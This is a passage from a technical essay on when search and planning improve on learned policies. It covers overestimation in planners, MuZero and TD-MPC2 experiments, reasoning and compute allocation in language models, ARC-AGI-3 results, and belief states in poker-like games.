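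$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{A^n}\right)^m.$$

With 10 actions and 1,000 plans, this probability is about 0.63 at a horizon of 3 steps and $10^{-7}$ at a horizon of 10. Reaching 0.63 at the longer horizon would take 10 billion plans.

An agent with a perfect value function wouldn't need to search here. It could try each of the 10 actions in its model and take the one that leads to the most valuable state. Practical planners therefore look only a few steps ahead and let a learned value function stand in for the rest. With a horizon of three steps, the score of a plan is

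$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 Q(s_3, \pi(s_3)).$$

This keeps the number of futures manageable, but makes the choice depend heavily on the errors in $Q$.

### Picking the most overrated option

Suppose 30 moves are equally good, and the estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest of 30 such errors is on average about two standard deviations above zero, so the move with the highest estimate looks about 0.10 better than it is. With 1,000 moves, it looks about 0.16 better. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the overestimate grows like $\sigma\sqrt{2\log L}$ for $L$ nearly tied options with errors of size $\sigma$.

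Choosing the most overrated move does no harm if the moves really are equally good. It can lead to worse choices when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose an agent knows that a familiar move is worth exactly 0.60, while 29 unfamiliar moves are worth 0.55 each and its estimates of them have the same errors as before. About 99% of the time, at least one of the 29 will look better than the familiar move.

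More generally, let $e(a)$ be the amount by which the search overrates action $a$. If the search replaces the policy's action $a_\pi$ with $a_s$, then

$$\text{true gain} = \text{predicted gain} - \big[e(a_s) - e(a_\pi)\big].$$

An error that affects two actions equally cancels out when the agent compares them, so a model can become more accurate without improving the agent's choices. Lu and colleagues showed this by running 128 candidate plans from each starting state in a simulator to see which ones worked. They compared 18 combinations of model, task and training method. Further training reduced prediction error in all 18, but significantly improved the choice of plan in only 7. On a task of moving a cube, prediction error fell by 23%, but 13% of the choices got better and 16% got worse.

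They then scored plans by combining the predictions of three separately trained copies of the model, with a penalty for disagreement. Combining the predictions partly averages out each copy's own errors. On the task of pushing a T-shaped block, the success rate rose from 89.6% to 92.0%. Giving a single model three times as many candidate plans left the success rate at 89.3%.

Searching harder can even turn a success into a failure. Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts*, varied how many times a planner revised one plan in the same block-pushing task. In one scene, the plan had a predicted cost of 19.7 after four revisions and succeeded. After twelve revisions, the predicted cost fell to 10.3, but the plan failed. This was the only one of eight scenes where the outcome changed, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often this happens.

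*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, if the set of possible policies is large enough, an imperfect model will rank some worse policy above a better one, unless it ranks all of them correctly or rates them all as equal. A planner may never have to compare two such policies, though, and the paper also derives a planning horizon within which a weaker guarantee holds.

### Good moves that get no visits

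A policy network can limit both problems by directing the search toward a few promising moves, but it can also hide a good one. In AlphaZero's selection rule, a move with a low prior from the policy network gets only a small exploration bonus. Suppose that the bonus has a weight of $c = 1$, values run from 0 to 1, and unvisited moves count as 0. One move is worth 0.5, has received all $N$ visits so far, and has all the prior except for the 0.05 that belongs to a second move. The second move gets its first visit when

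$$0.05\sqrt{N} > 0.5 + 0.95\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N},$$

which takes about 135 visits. With a prior of 0.01, it takes about 2,700, more than three times the 800 simulations that AlphaZero runs per move in training. The second move has to wait this long even if it wins at once. The opponent's replies face the same delay, so a search can also miss the refutation of its favorite move.

The wait depends on the settings. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) gives MuZero's version of the rule, which starts with $c = 1.25$ and raises it slowly as visits accumulate. This reduces the two waits to about 100 and 1,600 visits. Changing the value assumed for unvisited moves from 0 to 0.5, with $c = 1$, makes a bigger difference, reducing the waits to about 18 and 98 visits.

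Removing the prior is risky, because the prior also keeps the search away from moves that the other networks misjudge. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action whatever its prior. Performance collapsed, even when they also replaced the learned model with the real simulator. In Sokoban, after five simulations, enough to try each action once, taking the action with the highest estimated value worked much worse than following the policy network alone. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value estimates were least accurate for actions the agent rarely took.

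He et al. found the same pattern in MuZero's learned model. The model predicted rewards less accurately for action sequences the agent was less likely to take. When they removed the prior and scored positions by random play in the model, planning failed completely in two of three tasks.

Chess networks handle unusual moves better. In the tournament, both Leela and AlphaZero played better when they tried every legal move and chose the one the value head rated highest than when they followed the policy head. A prior is therefore less important to a search when the value network is more accurate on moves that the policy would reject.

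### Planning helps TD-MPC2 and harms MR.Q

Chang and colleagues compared two agents for continuous control, in which actions are quantities such as the torques on a robot's joints. The agents have similar designs, and each learns a model of the environment, a value function and a policy network. TD-MPC2 uses its model to plan before each action. It samples 512 three-step plans, including 24 from its policy network, and scores them with the formula above. It then draws new plans close to the best 64, repeating this for six rounds. It executes only the first action of the plan it selects, then plans again. MR.Q takes actions directly from its policy network, without planning. It learns to predict the environment only because this gives its other networks a better representation of the situation.

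The researchers gave MR.Q TD-MPC2's planner and removed planning from TD-MPC2, then compared each agent with and without planning on 17 tasks. Planning improved TD-MPC2 on 12 tasks and MR.Q on one. It helped TD-MPC2 on 11 of the 12 DeepMind Control Suite tasks but hurt it on four of the five Gym tasks.

The models' accuracy doesn't explain the difference. On the humanoid standing task, MR.Q's predictions of a plan's value were off by 4.0 on average and TD-MPC2's by 41.2, yet planning lowered MR.Q's score by 757 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 234. However, these errors are for the paths that the trained agents took, and MR.Q's predictions could still be poor for the unusual actions a planner considers.

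Chang and colleagues blame the way the agents learn their value functions. Training moves the estimate for an action toward

$$r + \gamma\,Q(s', \pi(s')),$$

where the planner chose the action that led to $s'$, but the policy network supplies the next action. An agent that acts from its policy network tends to correct its own optimism, since it takes the actions it overrates and gets less reward than it expected. When a planner chooses the actions, the agent may never try the one its policy network prefers. The overestimate then survives, and training the policy network to maximize $Q$ pushes it further toward overrated actions. Using the planner to choose the next action in the formula would remove the mismatch, but would require 256 searches for every training update.

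Measurements of the value functions support this explanation. Letting a planner collect MR.Q's training data led to overestimation in nearly every environment. The one task where planning helped MR.Q, controlling a four-legged robot, was the one with the least overestimation. TD-MPC2 overestimated less overall, but still overestimated heavily on the five tasks where planning hurt it.

Data collected by search can also correct a value function. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports that on one task, TD-MPC2 trained without planning greatly underestimated returns and predicted almost the same value for every episode. Training with planning made the errors much smaller. The planner's random samples can lead the agent to good actions that its policy network would not have produced.

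### Taking the lowest of ten estimates

Chang and colleagues built MRS.Q to counter the overestimation. It is a version of MR.Q that plans and has ten value functions instead of two. It uses the lowest of the ten estimates, both in training and when scoring plans. In the earlier example with 29 unfamiliar moves, a move worth 0.55 would now beat the familiar one only if all ten value functions overrated it by more than 0.05. If their errors were independent, this would happen with probability of about $10^{-8}$ per move. The protection is weaker in practice because networks trained on the same data share many errors.

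This caution can also mean missing good moves. An unfamiliar move that is really worth 0.65 would get a lowest estimate of about 0.57 on average, so it would usually lose to the familiar move worth 0.60.

Chang and colleagues tested MRS.Q on more than 50 tasks. Gym scores in the table are relative to TD3, an older algorithm whose score is set to 1. The other scores are average rewards divided by 1,000.

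| Agent | Plans before acting | Gym | Control Suite | Humanoid without hands | Humanoid with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | No | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with planning added | Yes | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| BMPC | Yes | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | Yes | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Taking the lowest estimate removed most of the harm that planning did to MR.Q. Whether the resulting method, MRS.Q, improves on MR.Q without search depends on the benchmark. The gain is large for the humanoid with hands, though planning had already helped MR.Q there before this change. On Gym the confidence intervals overlap, and on the Control Suite MRS.Q is slightly worse.

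Cutting the number of value functions from ten back to two lowered MRS.Q's score by 0.63 on Gym and 0.40 for the humanoid with hands, but by only 0.04 on the Control Suite. Chang and colleagues suggest that overestimation matters less there because rewards are frequent and episodes don't end early. When they kept the lowest estimate in training but scored plans by the average of the ten, the Gym score fell by 0.33. The method also slightly raised TD-MPC2's average score on all four benchmarks. These tests don't include MR.Q with ten value functions and no planner, so some of the improvement may come from the value functions alone.

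In TD-MPC2, the policy network performs worse than the planner, and the value function estimates the returns of that weaker policy. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (BMPC, 2025) narrows the difference by training the policy network to imitate the planner, much as expert iteration does. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) keeps the policy network close to the planner's actions for a similar reason. In Chang and colleagues' tests, it scored 0.44 on the humanoid with hands, twice TD-MPC2's score. Chang and colleagues object that the planner's choices change too quickly during training to be a good target. BMPC's results on three benchmarks are consistent with this objection, but it beat MRS.Q on the Control Suite.

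### Where planning contributes

Search can improve an agent even if it doesn't run when the agent acts. Hamrick and colleagues tested this by switching MuZero's search on and off in different roles across eight tasks, including Atari games, Sokoban, 9×9 Go and simulated robots. On their scale, a random policy scores 0% and full MuZero scores 100%.

| Use of search | Median score |
|---|---|
| One-step lookahead for training targets only | 46.7% |
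| Full search for training targets | 68.5% |
| Full search for choosing actions in training | 66.7% |
| Both | 90.3% |
| Both, and for choosing actions after training | 100% |

By the end of training, the network alone therefore provided most of the benefit of search. Searching after training substantially improved performance only in Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-jointed pendulum. Increasing the search from the usual number of simulations per action to 625 lowered the median score by 4.7 points. Using the real simulator instead of the learned model more than doubled the score on Ms. Pac-Man, but the median gain across tasks was only about 2 points. The simulator also contains information a player can't see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

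*AMBI* (Gao, Parr and Konidaris, 2026) suggests that decision-time computation works best when it also improves the value estimates. This newer system runs a short course of reinforcement learning before every action. It makes temporary copies of its policy and value networks, simulates 128 three-step futures from the current state, and uses them to update the value network 16 times and the policy 4 times. After eight such rounds, it acts from the improved copy. It also uses the lowest of ten value estimates in its training targets, following Chang and colleagues.

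This refinement improved on AMBI's stored policy on a set of simulated dog and humanoid tasks. By the end of training, AMBI had overtaken TD-MPC2 at making the humanoid walk and run, but TD-MPC2 did better overall on robot manipulation. In tests on one trained walking agent, the number of value updates mattered most. Refining the policy while keeping the value network fixed gave little improvement, as one would expect if the stored policy already had most of the improvement that the stored value estimates could provide.

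### When search reduces the amortization gap

Search helps only if some available action is better than the network's choice, and the search both considers that action within its budget and identifies it as better. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) measured how much of the possible gain can be lost when the better action isn't identified. It generated 16 candidate plans at each of 64 decision points from four tasks, and ran them all. Choosing at random succeeded 50.2% of the time, and always choosing a plan that worked, where there was one, would have succeeded 59.4% of the time. Choosing with a learned value function succeeded 51.6% of the time, which is about 15% of the possible gain over random choice.

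For search to help, the predicted gain in the earlier equation must exceed the extra amount by which search overestimates the value of its choice. Chess meets this condition unusually well because the rules supply a perfect model, the prior keeps most visits on sensible moves, and the value network is fairly accurate even for unusual moves. Search can then correct errors from the representation and generalization parts of the amortization gap, because it tests the policy's suggestion against positions further ahead. It corrects much less when the value function errs in the same positions as the policy.

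Search can't fix a badly chosen objective. Bansal and colleagues describe how robot controllers trained to reach a goal by the end of the plan can fail. If the controller replans after every few actions, each new plan pushes the deadline back, and the controller can approach the goal repeatedly without reaching it. The same problem may explain why the search method they tested did much worse when it replanned more often.

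The gain from search also has to justify the extra computation. A training run on one Gym task took 10 hours for MR.Q and 53 for MRS.Q, and planning accounted for most of the difference. If an agent will face the same kind of situation many times, more training may be a better use of computation. When Hamrick and colleagues put trained agents in unfamiliar Pac-Man mazes, search in the learned model helped slightly up to 125 simulations and then hurt. Even when search used the real simulator, scores levelled off well below that of an agent trained on those mazes.

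## Language models that reason before they act

A language model that reasons before it answers writes out its search as text. Training determines which possibilities the model considers and when it stops, whereas the designers of a chess program write its search procedure by hand.

A language model produces one token, a word or part of a word, per forward pass. If it answers at once, it makes an amortized decision. If it writes a chain of thought first, it gains serial steps that a single pass lacks. Let $s$ be the situation, $z$ the written reasoning and $a$ the action. Then

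$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid s)\,\pi(a \mid s, z).$$

The same network supplies both factors, and nothing forces the second one to choose the action that the reasoning favors.

A chain of thought counts as explicit search only if it compares alternatives. A model is searching if it writes down two chess moves, follows each for a few half-moves and picks the better one, but not if it adds up a column of figures step by step.

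### Depth, width and verifiers

*LLMs Improving LLMs* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes many ways of using extra computation in terms of width, which is how many lines of reasoning a program opens, and depth, which is how far it follows each one. Sampling many separate answers adds width, while a longer chain of thought adds depth.

If each attempt is right with probability $p$, then $N$ independent attempts include at least one right answer with probability

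$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

If each attempt has a probability $p = 0.2$ of being right, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts is right is 89%. But the program still has to pick the right answer. The simplest way is a majority vote, which fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. If 30% of attempts give the same wrong answer and only 20% give the right one, taking more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

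A verifier can do better by scoring the answers. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verifiers that score a finished answer from those that score each step. Scoring each step makes tree search possible, since a program can generate several next steps, score them and extend the best. But learned verifiers often lose accuracy on unfamiliar subjects, difficulty levels and formats. Choosing the highest of many scores then favors answers that the verifier overrates, as it does in a planner with an inaccurate value function. An exact check, such as running generated code against a good set of tests, avoids most of this problem.

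*Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) compared nine models on problems that included mathematics, calendar planning and navigation, and found that all the tasks could benefit from step-by-step reasoning. But Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute*, describe performance as rising only with the logarithm of computation, so if ten times as much computation adds five points, adding another five takes a hundred times the original amount. Studies disagree about whether longer reasoning also makes models more robust to misleading inputs.

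### Training the reasoning itself

Reinforcement learning treats writing as a decision process. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward arrives at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In its simplest form, training moves the parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[(R - b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

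where $R$ is the reward and $b$ is the average reward on that problem. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds only in the two attempts where it checked its arithmetic. The average is 0.25, so the successful attempts get a weight of 0.75 and the others −0.25. Training makes every token of the successful attempts more likely, including the ones that began the check.

Training on many problems teaches the model when to check a result, go back or try another approach. A chain of thought uses computation on the current problem, but the model learned how to direct that computation during training. It can search badly on a problem unlike the ones it trained on, and giving it more time may then just prolong the bad search.

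Liu and colleagues point out that exact checks require problems with accessible answers, and that many of these checks give feedback only at the end of long reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on its third benchmark of novel puzzles, likewise argues that reasoning models can automate a domain only if they already know enough about it and the domain provides exact feedback.

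Training can also move the results of reasoning back into a single pass. The model solves problems with long reasoning, a checker discards the wrong answers, and the model then trains to give the right ones directly or after fewer steps. This is the same idea as expert iteration, with the model's slow reasoning as the expert and its quick answering as the apprentice.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes a related loop in which a model invents new puzzles, solves them, verifies the solutions and trains on its own reasoning. With millions of puzzles, training could cover a type of problem so densely that the model hardly needs to adapt to new examples. The Foundation believes that this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. As evidence, it notes that Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's color code, in which 3 means green, although the prompt never gave it. This suggests that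 the model had seen similar puzzles in training, but it doesn't show how much the training reduced the need for reasoning. Such training can't remove that need entirely, because some problems require more serial steps than one pass through the model contains.

### What a model can do without writing steps

Researchers can measure how much a model has stored by making it answer without a chain of thought. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* does this for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 37 benchmarks, 31 of which require a single-token answer. The table compares some of GPT-6 Astra's scores with those of an earlier OpenAI model.

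| Benchmark, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder visual puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grids) | 3% | 15% |

The single-token versions are less demanding than the official ARC puzzles, which require a whole grid as the answer. The gain is still striking, because in spring 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation wrote that models without reasoning at test time still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1. Astra remains weak on sudoku and KenKen, where each entry constrains many others and a solver usually has to work through them in order.

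The study also estimates a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. The fitted curve has the form

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^k,$$

where $p$ is the probability of success, $t$ the human time and $h$ the horizon. For Astra's single-token answers, the best fit is $h = 2.5$ hours and $k = 0.276$. With so small a $k$, doubling the length of a task lowers the odds of success by only 17%. The same curve puts the length at which Astra succeeds 80% of the time at just one minute. Such a flat curve hardly pins down $h$, and the confidence interval runs from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest task in the set.

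To get a usable estimate, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the horizon to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to 1 hour. GPT-5.5's horizon is 3 minutes. A commenter objected that the upper limit comes almost entirely from the assumption, since Astra might well solve half of any new tasks that take people two to four hours. The researchers agree that the method isn't very principled. The data support a horizon above 8 minutes, but not a much more precise estimate.

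Estimates based only on math problems also show a jump. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a doubling time of nine months. That trend would have reached about 7 minutes by September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* cites the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes for Astra. The problem sets may differ in difficulty, and Greenblatt had a model estimate how long humans would take.

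Questions that chain several facts together give a clearer picture of how many steps Astra can do at once. Subramani wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, with no reasoning tokens. One question asks the model to find the inventor who gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Astra always got it right. Subramani then made the model work out which city was meant:

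| How the question identifies the city | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 30% | 100% |
| As the last capital down the Danube | 0% | 70% |
| As the last capital down the longest river through Ulm | 4% | 62% |
| As above, but with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 0% | 20% |

Each added step is easy, and Subramani estimates that a person who knew the facts could answer any such question in less than two minutes. So Astra can fail at a two-minute task while solving mathematics problems that take people half an hour. The time people take is a poor measure of the serial steps a network needs, because the network may have learned a shortcut for a problem that people solve slowly.

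Astra may also do more serial computation per token than earlier models. The researcher Sebastian Raschka discusses rumors that it is a looped transformer, which reuses its layers within each pass. Subramani suggests looping would help with chained questions even if the total depth less than doubled, because a later loop could look up a second fact in layers the first loop had already passed. If the number of loops were fixed, each pass would still have a fixed depth.

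Even meaningless text in a prompt can improve a model's accuracy. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 raised Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics by 12.4 points. The extra tokens give the network more places to store and combine intermediate results. The network processes the prompt in parallel, so the gain comes from extra computation at each step, not more serial steps. But on a numerical test of strategic reasoning, adding ten such tokens lowered accuracy by 14 points.

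### Learning when to think longer

A fixed budget gives easy questions more computation than they need and hard ones too little. Manvi and colleagues train a model to predict, at every token, both the score that its finished answer will get and the number of tokens left to write. The predictions use spare entries in the model's output, so they need no extra forward pass. A controller then decides which unfinished attempts to continue, drop or branch, in order to maximize

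$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i Z_i\big] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\text{tokens}] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{waiting time}],$$

where $Z_i$ is the final score of attempt $i$ and the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the price of computation and delay.

The first term depends on the whole distribution of scores. Suppose one attempt will certainly score 0.6 and another is equally likely to score 0.9 or 0.1. A rule based on average confidence would drop the second attempt because it averages only 0.5, but finishing both gives an expected best score of 0.75. On mathematics benchmarks of mixed difficulty, the method improved accuracy by up to 12% over majority voting at equal or lower average cost. The scores come from a learned verifier, so its mistakes affect the controller's decisions.

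Zheng and colleagues instead had an AI coding agent write the controller. The agent tested its programs on stored reasoning from four small models and revised them over five rounds, at a total cost of $39.90. On competition problems the agent hadn't used in its search, one setting of the controller matched a 64-sample majority vote (45.3% accuracy against 45.2%) with about 70% fewer tokens.

For agents that act in many steps, a common rule is to compute more when the model is uncertain. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, show that this rule can backfire. They measured the benefit of extra computation $T$ in a state $s$ as

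$$U(T,s) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid a = T(s)] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid a = \pi(s)],$$

which is the expected return from the action that the extra computation picks, minus the return from the model's first choice. They then correlated $U$ with the entropy of the model's output, a standard measure of uncertainty, for three models in six environments.

For Qwen3, the correlation was +0.32 on programming tasks but −0.33 on questions that require looking up information. On FEVER, a fact-checking task, it was −0.16 for Phi-3.5 and +0.43 for Llama 3.1. The researchers attribute these differences to two sources of uncertainty. A model may have several workable options, in which case trying them out helps, or it may lack the evidence it needs, in which case simulating possible continuations only adds more guesses.

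DIAL learns which case applies. At randomly chosen steps, it copies the environment, plays out both the model's first choice and the choice made with extra computation, and records which does better. It then fits a simple classifier to features such as entropy and the number of steps so far. Where the features predicted the benefit well, reversing the classifier's predictions lowered the success rate by 23 to 37 points, leaving it below the rate achieved without any extra computation. No correlation with entropy exceeded 0.43, so uncertainty alone is a weak guide to when extra computation helps, even when the direction of the relationship is known.

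### Knowing the better action and taking another

Some decision problems require an agent to try actions whose value it doesn't know. Suppose one slot machine pays 1 in 50% of rounds and another pays 1 in 80%. An agent tries each once. There is a 10% chance that the worse machine pays and the better one doesn't. If that happens and the agent then always plays the machine with the higher average so far, it will never return to the better one, whose average stays at 0 while the worse machine's average stays above 0. It loses an average of 0.3 per round as a result. An expected-utility maximizer with enough rounds left would try the better machine again, because what it learns can increase its later winnings by more than it expects to lose on the extra try.

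Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found this kind of greedy exploration in Google's Gemma 2 models. The models settled early on actions that had produced rewards and left others untried. They also often worked out correctly in their written reasoning which action a good exploration rule recommends, but then took a different one, which the researchers call a knowing-doing gap. In terms of the first equation in this section, the reasoning $z$ was right and the step from $z$ to the action was wrong. Leela's chess network fails in a similar way when its last layers override a winning move that earlier layers had found.

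Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning increased exploration and narrowed the gap, so their earlier training caused part of the failure.

### Searching through Go problems

In a Go life-and-death problem, the player must find the move that saves or kills a group of stones. In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave language models 600 of these problems, with either four candidate moves or none. They compared the models with two search programs that examined 200 continuations per problem. One was plain MCTS with no trained network, and the other was KataGo, a strong Go program whose network guides its search. Each cell shows accuracy with four candidates, then without any.

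| System | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% / 65% | 40% / 21% | 33% / 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52% / 28% | 28% / 11% | 34% / 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32% / 17% | 26% / 8% | 34% / 5% |
| Plain MCTS | 33% / 5% | 32% / 1% | 22% / 1% |
| KataGo | 97% / 49% | 75% / 46% | 58% / 43% |

Bai and colleagues converted each model's reasoning into a tree of the moves it considered. They argue that the models fail mostly because they organize their search badly, jumping between shallow checks of wrong moves instead of following the right one. Their measure of search efficiency tracks accuracy more closely than token count does.

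However, that measure can't separate poor search from poor intuition. 50% of it depends on how little effort goes to wrong moves, 30% on whether the first move considered is correct, and 20% on how early the correct move appears. A model that guesses the right move at once would score well without comparing moves. The results with four candidates also don't show much hidden knowledge of Go, since random guessing would get 25% and most models score only slightly higher on the medium and hard problems.

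Bai and colleagues read through failed attempts and found models misreading coordinates, losing track of the stones and overlooking the opponent's replies, as well as managing branches badly. They conclude that these problems combine. Comparing the two search programs also shows how much intuition contributes. With the same budget, KataGo solved 43% of the hard open problems and plain MCTS solved 1%.

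Gemini 3.1 Pro beat KataGo on easy problems without candidate moves. KataGo was trained to win whole games, so it may sometimes have chosen a move elsewhere on the board. The tests don't include GPT-6 Astra or other models from late 2026. Astra scored 78% on chess puzzles without written reasoning, which suggests that tactical intuition, at least, has improved a lot.

### ARC-AGI-3

Newer models have made the fastest visible progress on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently an agent explores. It consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells. Each game has at least six levels. The agent gets no instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with the number people take. Reasoning between actions doesn't count, so an agent can use any amount of computation for each decision.

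People can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, but in March 2026 the best models scored below 1%. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the standard setup, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. Two November posts by Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, give 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winner of the year's open competition, a smaller system that can run offline, scored 72.56%.

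ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores in two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup, the provider adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses old parts of the conversation.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
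| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard setup, maximum effort scores 27.5 points higher than no reasoning, though a little reasoning scores lower than none. Maximum effort also costs about half as much as no reasoning ($26,098 against $49,791), presumably because better decisions shorten the games. With the adapter, effort hardly matters. An agent that loses its earlier work has to reason at every step to reconstruct the rules of the game before it can plan. Constantin (2026) credits the high score to the setup in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, but the model is the same in both columns and still has to discover the rules itself.

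With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to explore less efficiently than people even after learning to solve the games. It observes that leading models generally carry out a solution about as efficiently as a person once they understand the game. This is good evidence that the newest models can explore well and act on what they learn when the rules are deterministic. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't include tasks with random rewards, such as slot machines, where an agent has to repeat an action many times to learn its value. Models could still explore greedily in those tasks.

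In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code while it played. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added combat rules and a model of the patrols' movements. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. Across the games it also wrote search algorithms and planners, so it used its trained policy to build an explicit search for a game it had never seen.

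## Poker and Stratego: exploitability with and without search

In chess, both players see the whole board, so a position has the same value however the game reached it. In poker, players hide their cards, and in Stratego, the identity of their pieces. The right action then depends on what the opponent could be hiding, and what a bet reveals about the opponent's cards depends on how they would have played other hands. "The more you bluff, the more your opponent expects it," the computer scientist Gabriele Farina says in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026). A search designed for chess doesn't account for how an opponent's strategy changes what their actions reveal, and it can produce strategies that lose heavily to an opponent who knows them.

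### A bluffing game with three cards

Suppose Ann and Ben have put two chips in the pot. Ann holds an ace or a queen with equal probability, and Ben holds a king. Both players know Ben's card and the odds on Ann's. Ann can check, and the higher card takes the pot, or she can bet two more chips. If she bets, Ben can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet, and then the higher card wins the pot.

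Ann should always bet with the ace, since a bet never earns her less than a check. With the queen, she bluffs with probability $b$. When Ben faces a bet, the probability that Ann has the queen is therefore $q = b/(1+b)$. Calling gains Ben four chips against a queen and costs him two against an ace, so its expected value is

$$4q - 2(1-q) = 6q - 2,$$

while folding is worth 0. If Ann never bluffs, calling loses two chips on average. If she always bluffs, it gains one. Ben has the same king and sees the same bet in both cases. Even when Ann really has the ace, the value of Ben's position depends on what she would have done with the queen.

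In the Nash equilibrium, Ann bluffs with half of her queens and Ben calls half of her bets. Ann then averages 3 chips with the ace and 0 with the queen, or 1.5 overall.

Against Ann's equilibrium strategy, calling and folding are both worth 0 to Ben, so always folding maximizes his expected utility just as well as calling half the time. But if Ann learns that Ben always folds, she can bet every hand and take two chips each time. If she learns that he always calls, she can stop bluffing and still average two chips per hand. Both habits have an exploitability of half a chip per hand.

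### Public belief states

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) shows how this makes ordinary search fail. In its version of rock-paper-scissors, the stakes double whenever either player picks scissors. The equilibrium strategy is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who plays this mix, all three choices are worth zero. A search that looks one move ahead and uses the equilibrium value of each resulting position gets three zeros, so it can't find the 40-40-20 mix. If it always picks rock, an opponent can play paper and win a point per round.

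The remedy is to make the players' beliefs part of the position. A public belief state consists of what everyone has seen and the probability of each hand that each player might hold. Brown and colleagues explain it with a game in which each player gets one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, only a referee can see the players' cards. On each turn, a player announces the probability of folding, calling or raising with each possible card. The referee then picks an action at random, using the probabilities announced for the player's actual card.

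Everyone can now update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. In the bluffing game, Ann would announce that she always bets with the ace and bets half the time with the queen. If the referee then announces a bet, both players raise the probability of the ace from 1/2 to 2/3. Neither player knows anything that the other doesn't, so the new game has perfect information, as chess does, yet it is strategically identical to the original. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, every public belief state has a single value, which search requires.

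The drawback is that belief states and "actions" are large. In the 52-card game, a belief state contains 104 probabilities and each "action" consists of 156. The argument also assumes that the players know each other's policies. A program doesn't know the policies of real opponents, so the beliefs it relies on about their cards can be wrong.

### Recomputing a strategy safely

In subgame solving, a program recomputes its strategy during play for the part of the game it has reached. Suppose Ben worked out the equilibrium before the game, has forgotten it, and now faces a bet. He could assume that Ann bets with one queen for every two aces and pick the best reply. This method is unsafe because it treats the proportion of queens as fixed. As shown above, it would allow him to fold every time.

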